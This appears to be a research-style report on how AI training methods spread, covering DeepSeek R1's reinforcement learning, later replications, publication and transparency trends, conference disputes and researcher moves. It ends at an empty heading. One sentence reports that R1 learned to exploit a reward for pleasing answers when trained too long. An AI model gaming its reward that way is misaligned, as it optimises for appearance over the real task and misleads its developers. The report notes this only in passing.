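DeepSeek released a smaller preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024 (newsletter article *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*) and the full model, R1, in January 2025. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2% for the December version of o1. DeepSeek let anyone download the weights and described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

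DeepSeek's researchers first trained a model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to the base version of DeepSeek-V3, without showing it worked solutions beforehand. They replaced the learned reward model used in 2024 with fixed rules. A maths answer earned a reward if it matched the known solution, and a program earned one if it passed its tests. Either could earn a further reward for the right format.

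| | DeepSeekMath | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 billion weights | 671 billion, with 37 billion active for each token |
| Starting point | Model already trained on worked solutions | Base model |
| Rewards | Learned reward model | Fixed rules |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Longest answer allowed | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Drift penalty (β) | 0.04 | 0.001 |
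| Gain from training | 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH | 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 |

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. The answers were also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To fix this in R1, the team first trained the base model on a few thousand cleaned-up examples and ran reinforcement learning. They then kept about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model, added 200,000 other examples, trained on all of these and ran reinforcement learning again. The company puts the rental cost of this work at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

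Moonshot published a report on its model Kimi k1.5 in the same month. It also claimed to have matched o1, and to have done so without a value model, a tree search through possible solutions or scores for individual steps. Unlike DeepSeek, it did not release the weights. Since the two reports came out at almost the same time, neither company can have learned the approach from the other's paper.

### What the papers leave out

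The central idea of R1-Zero is to have a strong base model write many long answers to problems with checkable solutions, then train it to make the better-than-average answers more likely. An employee could pass that on in one sentence, but a team that heard only that sentence would still have a great deal to work out.

The team would have to choose a base model, and with a small one the method could seem not to work. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, which repeated themselves as their answers grew longer and did not improve meaningfully on the AIME. It made progress with models of 32 billion weights and more. The team would also need problems with answers it could check reliably. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites that do not publish their tests. It had an older model write test generators, then used known correct and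 incorrect submissions to decide which tests to keep.

Some of the necessary knowledge is a single number, such as the value of 10 that DeepSeek chose for ε in the first training stage of R1. By the printed formula, ρ could then rise to 11, and the lower limit of −9 had no effect because a ratio of probabilities is never negative. The researchers warn that a lower ε discards the training signal from many tokens, while a higher one makes training unstable. The January paper gave the formula but not this value, which appeared in the revised text that accompanied publication in *Nature* that September.

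The revised text contains other warnings that a newcomer would otherwise have to discover by experiment. DeepSeek rewarded pleasing answers only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because the model learned to exploit that reward if training went on too long. The researchers also tried scoring individual reasoning steps and searching through solutions as DeepMind's Go programs do, but neither worked well enough for large-scale training. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek R1 is now a peer-reviewed AI model* reports that DeepSeek clarified its training data during peer review. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand".

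DeepSeek released code for running its models but not for training them. It describes the training system as four connected modules that generate answers, run the scoring models, check answers by rule and update the weights. The modules move models in and out of the chips' memory between phases. A competent team could build something similar from this description, but would have to do its own debugging.

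*DAPO* (March 2025), a paper by Yu and colleagues on a team led by the Chinese company ByteDance, measured part of the gap. The team applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and reached 30% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek had reached 47% with reinforcement learning on the same base model. After several changes to the method, the ByteDance team reached 50% and released its code and data. It therefore made up for the missing know-how through its own experiments within about two months of R1's release.

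### Replications and refinements, 2025 and 2026

*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes several of the DAPO changes. The first discards any question that the model always or never answers correctly, since the model learns nothing from it. Another raises the upper limit of the clipping band, which helps with unlikely words. With ε at 0.2, a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the clip takes effect, even if it begins a line of reasoning that works. DeepSeek had handled this problem with its very large ε. DAPO also gives every token equal weight, whereas the original formula gives every answer equal weight, so each token in a long answer counts for less. Finally, DAPO drops the drift penalty.

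Later developers adopted only some of these changes. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to use tools while solving mathematics problems, adopts the wider band and drops the penalty but keeps the original weighting of answers. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), published more than two years after DeepSeekMath, also keeps that weighting and omits the penalty. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) cites about half a dozen other variants, including TreeRPO and GTPO.

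The method also spread to other kinds of work. *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, a March 2025 survey, describes SWE-RL, which used GRPO to train a model to repair software. The reward came from a simple comparison between the model's repair and the one human programmers had made. The model solved 41.0% of the problems in a standard test.

Some of the followers used more than the published method. *RLVE* (2025) cites DeepScaleR, a project that, according to its title, surpassed o1-preview with a 1.5-billion-weight model. DeepScaleR started from a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs, so it combined reinforcement learning with distillation. In DeepSeek's own comparison, a 32-billion-weight model scored 47.0% on the AIME after reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% after training on R1's solutions, which suggests how much distillation can contribute.

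GRPO may not have been essential. When DeepSeek compared it with PPO on a 16-billion-weight model, PPO did considerably worse at the default setting in most open-source software. PPO nearly matched GRPO after the researchers changed one parameter, which governs how PPO assigns credit to earlier parts of an answer. A company that had never read DeepSeekMath could have achieved most of the same performance by carefully tuning PPO, an algorithm from 2017, and using more memory.

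### Three explanations of R1

The first possible explanation is that DeepSeek built R1 from published work, including its own. PPO dates from 2017, and in 2020 Schulman published the formula that GRPO uses to estimate drift. Researchers at Google described chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. By one count, 12 of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built, came from elsewhere. Several members of the DeepSeekMath team also became core contributors to R1, so they brought tacit knowledge as well as the published method. Among them was Junxiao Song, who proposed GRPO and introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics.

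Published work also included ideas that DeepSeek tried and dropped, such as scoring each reasoning step, so the literature did not show which approach would work. It explains where the components came from better than why DeepSeek combined them at this scale in late 2024.

The release of o1 might explain the timing. OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked and kept improving with more compute, which gave other developers a strong reason to spend money on it. The effect would resemble what Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities found at Google and DeepMind after GPT-3. DeepSeek released its preview only two months after o1, which could mean that its research was already well advanced. But R1-Zero's final training run took only about 198 hours on 512 chips, so a prepared team could have run many experiments in the four months between o1's release and January.

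DeepSeek ran about 10,000 training steps on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had released in August 2024. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek's sentence about the experiment is ambiguous and may mean that the run took place before o1's launch. If so, DeepSeek had a modest version of the method working before OpenAI revealed anything, and o1 could at most have persuaded it to expand the project. Dated internal records would show when the run took place, but DeepSeek has not published any.

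Developers also may not act quickly on a hint. If nostalgebraist's reading of the capability scores is right, Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI, and most of that delay came after DeepSeek had published a recipe.

The remaining explanation is that DeepSeek trained on its rivals' outputs, as American companies and officials have alleged. DeepSeek's researchers said that R1's success did not depend on such training, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, which summarises documents released with the *Nature* paper. *DeepSeek-R1* is more qualified. It says that the researchers trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of pretraining. It also acknowledges that some of the web pages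 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly.

Several facts count against copying as the main cause. DeepSeek says the base model's knowledge cutoff was July 2024, two months before o1 appeared, and OpenAI hid nearly all of o1's reasoning. Older OpenAI models were poor sources of reasoning to copy, since GPT-4o solved about a tenth of the AIME problems and R1-Zero solved nearly four-fifths. DeepSeek also ran the Qwen experiment to rule out any exposure to o1's reasoning, starting from a model that predates o1.

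A smaller contribution is still possible. Reinforcement learning can reward good answers only if the base model sometimes produces them, and DeepSeek says that the reasoning in its pretraining data helped the model do so. Some of that reasoning may have come from GPT-4. The Qwen experiment does not rule this out, because web pages with GPT-4's answers were common well before August 2024. Outsiders cannot check the rest of DeepSeek's account without the pretraining data, which DeepSeek has not released.

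Published work therefore explains most of the method. o1 probably made DeepSeek more willing to invest in it, though nobody can say by how much. Rivals' outputs may have improved the base model, but they are a poor explanation for the jump from 15.6% to 77.9%, which happened during reinforcement learning on problems with known answers.

### Leak or independent discovery

A leak can be hard to distinguish from independent rediscovery when two organisations produce the same result within weeks of each other. Two events in autumn 2026 show why, though both concern mathematics rather than training methods.

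The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a conjecture that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the problem's size. OpenAI's AI refuted it in work the company released on 26 October 2026 (*The New York Times*, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and stated that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. If that date is right, Anthropic's model cannot have learned the idea from OpenAI's release ten days later. An earlier leak in either direction is still possible, but independent discovery is plausible because both companies had very capable models and access to the same literature. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that OpenAI's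 refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Those researchers already had a proof to read, so their speed is evidence of how quickly a published result spreads.

The other case led to an open dispute, covered by *Live Science* in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) and by KDnuggets in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026). *Live Science* reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having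 seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had given its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, written with heavy help from AI, on 20 November. It shows that infinite speeds can arise without any outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). The proof confirms that they were working seriously on the problem but does not establish what OpenAI knew in September. Agent logs might show when the method first appeared in OpenAI's search. They would be less useful for finding out whether somebody at the company chose the problem or the approach because of a rumour.

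There is usually even less evidence for training methods. Mathematicians can compare two published proofs to see whether they share an unusual step, but OpenAI's announcement of o1 included no training recipe to compare with DeepSeek's. Outsiders therefore do not know whether the two companies discovered the same method or different ones that work about equally well.

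## Counts of what companies publish and disclose

OpenAI revealed almost nothing about how it trained o1, while DeepSeek described R1's training in detail four months later. To find out which practice is more typical, researchers have counted AI companies' papers and scored what the companies reveal about their models.

### Papers from AI start-ups

In July 2026 John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist who studies research practices, and colleagues posted a preprint about AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. Celina Zhao reported on it for the journal *Science*, and Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* reprints much of her report. The team identified 317 AI unicorns that existed at some point from 1998 to 2025, then searched for papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author. Those positions usually go to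 whoever did most of the work or led the project.

The unicorns had 2,077 publications, including 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints. More than half of the companies had none. The top 5% of companies, about 16, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. In 2025 the unicorns produced about one in every 1,000 AI papers. Much of the output came from a few people. OpenAI has roughly 4,500 employees, but only eight researchers there had written five or more of the papers.

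Companies based in China consistently published more than those based in the United States. The sample covers every kind of AI company, so this doesn't establish that Chinese developers of language models share more of their training methods. Megvii, a Chinese computer-vision company, was the second most cited, after OpenAI. A Hacker News commenter who had looked at the preprint's ranking also listed two self-driving companies, Waymo and Momenta, above Anthropic.

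The definition of a unicorn excludes publicly traded companies such as Google, Meta and Alibaba, so the count leaves out Google's transformer paper. The search also left out blog posts, technical reports and code. In *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on the preprint, Avijit Ghosh of the model-hosting company Hugging Face describes a "blogification" of research, in which start-ups announce results on their own websites because peer review can take months or years.

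This omission is serious when studying how methods spread. The web post in which OpenAI announced o1 would add nothing to the count, although it may have influenced rivals more than most papers do. The training code that ByteDance's team released with DAPO would not count separately from the paper, though it saves other teams a lot of debugging. Ghosh would prefer to ask whether a company has released enough code, data or weights for others to check its work and build on it.

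### What developers reveal about their models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, addresses a question closer to Ghosh's. It scored 13 companies on how many of 100 specified pieces of information they adequately disclosed about their flagship models. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024.

Both scores are out of 100 but are not directly comparable. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025, adding more on where companies get their data and how people use the models. They also scored four companies for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), and all four ranked in the bottom half. In 2024 every company submitted a report on its own practices, often with information it had never published. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for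 six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek.

Comparing the same companies in both years avoids one of these problems. Amazon lost two points, Anthropic five, Google six, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The average loss for these six is 15.5 points, but without Meta and Mistral it is under seven, a drop that the new indicators might explain. Cases where a company stopped disclosing a particular fact are better evidence. AI21 Labs, for example, gave its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but withheld the figure in 2025, even though the company was among the three highest scorers.

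The index is also an imprecise tool for studying methods. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) covered everything from data labour to user feedback, and the 2025 edition is just as broad. Of its 34 indicators on the making of a model, 20 are about data, nine are about compute and five are about everything else. A company can therefore gain many points without revealing anything a rival could use in training. It can also publish a valuable method and still score badly, as DeepSeek did. The data indicators do matter for the spread of know-how, because much of the measured progress comes from data. IBM was the only company to give enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data.

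Training code conveys more of a method than most papers do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without their training code, and made the code fully open source for only four. In 2020, models with no released training code and models with fully open-source code were about equal in number. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer disclose the number of weights, the dataset size or the length of training for several of their largest models. The totals are approximate because Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand and keeps adding to the list. The report gives 50 American models for 2025, while its web version, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), gives 59.

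The number of AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, but universities wrote 68% of them and industry only 11.5%. Industry produced almost 92% of the notable models in 2025. Most AI papers therefore come from people who do not train frontier models, so the total could rise even if frontier developers published less and less about training.

### Publication rules and current practice

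For about a decade, large technology companies attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, leading companies began asking employees after ChatGPT's release to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing.

Google DeepMind's publication rules are the best documented. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of that report, adds that researchers needed several approvals to publish. DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer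 papers for general use now."

These accounts come from unnamed current and former staff, but DeepMind did not deny changing its rules. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that the company said it remained committed to publication and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

The ByteDance team took only about two months after R1's release to improve on DeepSeek's published method, so a six-month embargo could let DeepMind use a method in one model, and start on the next, before outsiders begin working from the paper. But Cottier guessed that another developer would have made one of OpenAI's GPT-3-era discoveries within about six months anyway. If that is typical, rivals will find some embargoed methods on their own before the embargo ends.

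Google has also been slow to publish documents about finished models. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Google published a six-page card three weeks later. The lawmakers objected because Google had promised governments information about safety testing. A card that short would not have told rivals much about training.

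OpenAI and Anthropic now publish selected measurements, such as their pretraining losses, but withhold the training methods behind them. Wan and colleagues found the two companies' disclosures very similar in 2025. Anthropic had disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI had, and more. The two exceptions were OpenAI's rewards for people who report flaws in its AI and its policy on keeping and deleting user data, neither of which would help anyone train a model.

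Among the six companies that appear in all three editions of the transparency index, Meta had the highest score in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that Meta did not publish a technical report for its open-weight Llama 4 models. Outsiders could examine the models' structure but had to guess at much of the training.

Chinese developers vary more in openness than their reputation suggests. DeepSeek was open about R1 but withheld the model's training code and pretraining data. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models have become common starting points for other teams' experiments, including DeepSeek's and ByteDance's. Still, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta averaged about 30 points in the transparency index, below the average for all 13 companies. Moonshot kept the weights of Kimi k1.5 private but released those of Kimi K3 in the summer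 of 2026.

### Why companies publish at all

A company that publishes a method gives it to competitors and usually gets little legal protection in return. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas told *Science* that drug companies can protect published discoveries with patents, while AI companies have learned that they often gain little from disclosure. Google patented parts of the transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta doubts that anyone pays Google to use them.

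Recruitment is one reason for companies to publish anyway, since researchers want future employers and colleagues to see their work. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks AI staff, told Nolan that DeepMind's stricter rules may have weakened one of its main attractions. The evidence is only that the two changes happened at the same time. Staff also mentioned large pay offers from rivals, low morale and the shift from open-ended research to products. Secrecy has not stopped Anthropic from recruiting. By Zeki's figures, it hired 22 researchers and engineers in 2025 for each one who left.

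Publishing also builds a company's reputation among customers, investors and scientists. Ioannidis asks how anyone can judge whether a company's results are real and reproducible if it documents nothing. Yet a company can get much of the credit from results alone, as OpenAI did with o1. Recruitment and reputation may therefore give companies more reason to publish something than to publish a complete method.

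A company that wants outsiders to improve its work has to reveal more. Because the ByteDance team released DAPO, DeepSeek and Alibaba could adopt its improvements to their own work for free. Publication can also make a company's design a standard that other people write software for and new engineers learn. Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania told The Wire China that innovations from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team had changed practices across the industry (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026). A company that is behind may benefit most from publishing, because it has fewer valuable secrets to lose and more to gain from other people's improvements. That would help explain why Chinese developers have released more than their American rivals.

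### Conferences

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest AI conference, received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Stanford HAI counted about 26,000 attendees in 2025, in person or online.

A conference paper often contains more usable detail than a company's blog post. In its handbook for authors, NeurIPS (2026) requires enough information for others to reproduce the results and encourages authors to submit their training code. Peer review also spreads ideas months before publication. Reviewers cannot see submissions from their own employer or from anywhere they have worked in the past three years, so every paper goes to people at other organisations. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to use what they read before it becomes public, but it would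 be hard to prove that a reviewer had used an idea at work.

Much of the exchange happens outside the main programme. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops, which are small meetings on a single subject, for its 2026 conference. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, with satellite events in Paris and Atlanta. Presenters also stand beside their posters and answer questions, including about what failed. In its August newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) also invited people to teach techniques behind many recent papers, such as new training methods. The teachers need not have invented the technique, and their notebooks and videos will go into a free public collection. Nobody records the conversations, so it is unknown how much people share through them.

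A dispute in 2026 showed how quickly politics can disrupt it. On 23 March the organisers published a handbook that barred submissions from institutions under US sanctions and linked to a US Treasury search tool that covered a wide range of restrictions. The wording appeared to exclude Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and dozens of other Chinese organisations. It would have shut out the second most cited company in Ioannidis's data. Chinese researchers had presented more papers than American researchers at the 2025 conference, and Tsinghua University had overtaken Google as the largest contributor.

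The China Computer Federation called for a boycott, and some Chinese scientists declined to help run the review process. The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists, stopped funding travel to NeurIPS 2026, according to its *Statement* (2026), dated 27 March. It also said it would not count papers accepted there as representative achievements in applications for its own projects.

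The organisers reversed their decision the same day. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and said that a misunderstanding with its lawyers had led it to link to restrictions much broader than those it had to follow. The new link led to a list of people and companies under sanctions, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The conference must still obey US sanctions law, but it again welcomed submissions from all institutions that comply with that law.

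The association kept its policy despite the apology. In April a Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared it would harm their careers. This is one person's impression, and an earlier dispute gives reason to treat it with caution. According to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a Chinese report on another large AI conference, Chinese researchers submitted the most papers even after the China Computer Federation had lowered its rating of the conference. Visa problems then kept many of them from attending, so they missed the conversations there, although their written methods still reached other countries.

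Joint research has been declining for longer. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that AI collaboration between China and the United States peaked in 2019. Co-authors share failed attempts and half-finished code as well as results, so fewer joint papers probably mean that researchers in the two countries share less tacit knowledge, even if each side still reads everything the other publishes.

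### Hidden reasoning text

Companies must also decide whether to show the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's, and AI companies now commonly cite the risk of distillation. A worked solution gives a student model every step to train on as well as the answer, which helps to explain why training on R1's solutions worked so well for DeepSeek's smaller models. Developers of open-weight models such as R1 cannot hide this text, because anyone who runs the model can read it.

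The practice became controversial among mathematicians once AI began to solve famous problems. *当AI批量产出科研成果*, published in the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报 on 24 November 2026, reports objections from several academics. Fields Medalist Yu Deng argued that companies announcing major mathematical results should publish the chain of thought behind them. Human mathematicians give talks explaining how they reached a breakthrough, and Deng saw no reason to exempt companies.

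Bin Dong of Peking University took the more moderate position that a company announcing a result should publish a proof others can check, along with any other material they need, and open up the research process as far as possible. Dong treated the release of weights and training data as a separate question. Xiting Wang of Renmin University proposed releasing information in tiers. Everyone would see the key steps and which parts people and models had contributed. Independent researchers could examine fuller records under controlled access, with agreed limits on their use.

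A machine-checked proof can settle whether a theorem is true without any reasoning text. The text is more useful for learning how the model found the proof and for deciding who deserves credit, as in the dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem. But Wang and Dong both warn that a chain of thought may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. The text would also reveal little about the rewards and settings used in training. Companies that hide it mainly prevent others from copying what a model can do, and to a lesser extent protect the method used to train it.

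### Papers as a measure of the flow of ideas

A count gives every paper the same weight. DeepSeekMath counts as one paper for 2024, though developers were still modifying its method two years later. A company could halve its count by dropping minor results, or keep its count steady while withholding its only important method.

Annual totals also hide delays. If DeepMind held every strategic paper for six months, its output would dip for half a year and then return to normal, but rivals would still learn each method six months later than before.

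Citations are closer to a record of use, but a company that adopts a method from a paper leaves a citation only if it publishes too. Secretive companies may therefore appear to learn little from others even when they follow published research closely.

Researchers can get a better measure by tracing each part of a finished model's design to its source, as in the count of DeepSeek-V3's borrowed innovations. This works only when the developer has described the model, so only people inside OpenAI or Anthropic could do it for those companies' latest systems.

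## Records of researchers changing employers and countries

A researcher who changes jobs can bring the new employer knowledge that publication counts don't measure. Analysts track these moves through public career records and papers' author lists, which show where people went but little about what they brought with them.

### What a researcher can take to a new job

US law lets employees keep the general skill they gain at work. An engineer who has learned to recognise an unstable training run, or to judge which experiments deserve scarce chips, can use that ability anywhere. But the law protects trade secrets, meaning valuable business information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep confidential. Source code, training logs and a list of settings for an unreleased model would normally qualify. An engineer who memorises a confidential training recipe and repeats it to a new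 employer may break the law just as if they had copied the file, but this is much harder to prove.

Failed experiments are a grey area. Suppose an engineer had left DeepSeek before it published its account of R1. They could have told a new employer that scoring each step of the model's reasoning had not worked at scale, and that a 7-billion-weight model would hardly improve from the same training that improved a larger one. The first warning might have saved the new team months of work, and the second might have stopped it from abandoning a good idea after poor results in a small test.

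Knowledge that a process does not work can be a trade secret. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, extends the definition to the results of long and expensive research proving such a failure. But an engineer who advises colleagues against an experiment seems to be exercising ordinary judgement, and the former employer will rarely hear about it.

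Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, courts can forbid people to use or disclose trade secrets but cannot stop them from taking a new job. Any conditions a court puts on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows.

### Moves between companies

In the summer of 2025 Meta recruited heavily from its rivals for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. OODA Loop, a technology news site, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, often made personal offers to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. TechCrunch reported that June that one recruit, Trapit Bansal, had worked on o1 at OpenAI. Meta also hired all three researchers from OpenAI's Zurich office, who had announced their move from DeepMind to OpenAI in December 2024. People who move as a group can keep working as a team, so they probably bring more tacit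 knowledge than the same number of people hired separately.

Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), an unreviewed list compiled by software, records 41 publicly reported moves between seven frontier developers up to August 2026. Twenty-four of them were to Meta. Journalists mostly report on famous researchers and enormous pay offers, so a list like this is a poor guide to how often ordinary engineers move.

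Two of the best-known moves came in June 2026. On 17 June Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, announced a move to OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026), Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion less than two years earlier to bring Shazeer and a team of researchers back from the start-up Character.AI. Shazeer is a co-inventor of the transformer and first author of an influential 2017 paper on mixture of experts, but both ideas have been public for nine years. OpenAI stood to gain more from Shazeer's knowledge of recent work on Gemini, most of which Google has not published.

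Two days later, John Jumper announced that he was moving from DeepMind to Anthropic, as Singh reported in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed him. They are best known for their work in biology, so their moves may have done less to spread methods for training language models than the publicity suggested.

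The most systematic data come from Zeki, whose analysis Nolan describes. It used public information compiled in August 2026 on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, excluding managers, executives and interns. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These three direct competitors therefore hired 60% of the people who left, who took their knowledge with them. Others start companies. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop.

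SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose software tracks the careers of more than 650 million professionals, has measured staff retention. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* defines retention as the share of employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later.

| Company | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Still there after two years (SignalFire) |
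|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22, in 2025 | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2, in the third quarter of 2026 | 78% |
| OpenAI | 5.7, in 2025 | 67% |
| Meta | 3, in 2025 | 64% |

SignalFire's and Zeki's measures rank DeepMind very differently, partly because they cover different years. SignalFire published its report in May 2025, just before Meta's hiring campaign, and DeepMind's ratio in Zeki's data had been about 12 to 1 as recently as 2023. By SignalFire's count, about eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who went the other way, and the ratio for moves between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1. Some of the DeepMind imbalance arose because DeepMind had many more people who could leave.

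Growth also distorts Zeki's ratio. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by about 97%. If 2025 was a typical year, Anthropic's ratio of 22 means that it lost about seven people and hired about 159 for every 100 it had at the start of the year. OpenAI would have lost about 21 and hired about 118 per 100. The new hires at both companies would have brought knowledge from a previous job or university.

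Nolan also reports a "net loss" of language-model expertise at DeepMind, because specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. But DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, so it gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. The company was therefore acquiring know-how from elsewhere while losing some of its own to rivals.

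### Moves between countries

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, states that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. But the only measure of mobility it gives is net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. The 12-month rolling average for the US peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. If the 89% comes from the same series, the 2017 figure was about 236, and 210 more departures could account for the whole decline with no change in arrivals.

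The flow is also tiny compared with the 220,520 AI authors and inventors that the chapter counts in the United States. Zeki also supplied these data, and identified people outside China from their papers, datasets and models. The chapter charts flows for 21 countries, but China is not one of them, so readers cannot work out from it how many people left the United States for China.

The evidence is better for one Chinese company, DeepSeek. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston studied the careers of everyone named on its main technical papers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025) covered five papers with 223 authors. Zegart and Johnston's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, added the papers on DeepSeek V3.2 and V4, bringing the total to 356 authors.

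Past affiliations could be established for 271 of these authors. Of those, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had worked or studied in the United States, and most of them are now in China. Of all the researchers who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Thirteen had spent five years or more in the United States, and most of those returned too, so a long stay did not make people noticeably more likely to remain.

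This counts against the idea that DeepSeek depended mainly on people trained in America, though it doesn't show that their contribution was small. The 80 researchers with American experience were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Zegart and Johnston describe them as carrying methods built inside the American research system, but affiliation records can't show which methods. In the first study, 63% of those with US ties had spent only one year in the US. Someone who spends a year at a university mostly learns things the university will publish anyway, and is unlikely to learn how OpenAI trains its models.

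The study may reveal more about how DeepSeek keeps its knowledge. The same 31 people are listed on all seven papers, so a core team has stayed together from the company's early models to V4. Those people know which experiments failed, including ones that none of the papers mention.

Researchers who return from a frontier developer are more likely to know unpublished training methods. Yonghui Wu left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance. Tencent made Shunyu Yao, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist in December 2025. These cases do not show how common such returns are.

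China has reportedly tried to limit movement in the other direction. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. *The Information* then reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's owner held their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If they are accurate, DeepSeek published a paper on R1's training methods while some of the people who wrote it could not easily go abroad to discuss it. This would make sense if the authorities thought the staff knew valuable things that the paper left out. But officials also reportedly feared that the United States might detain Chinese executives, a concern unrelated to training methods.

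### Non-compete clauses and notice periods

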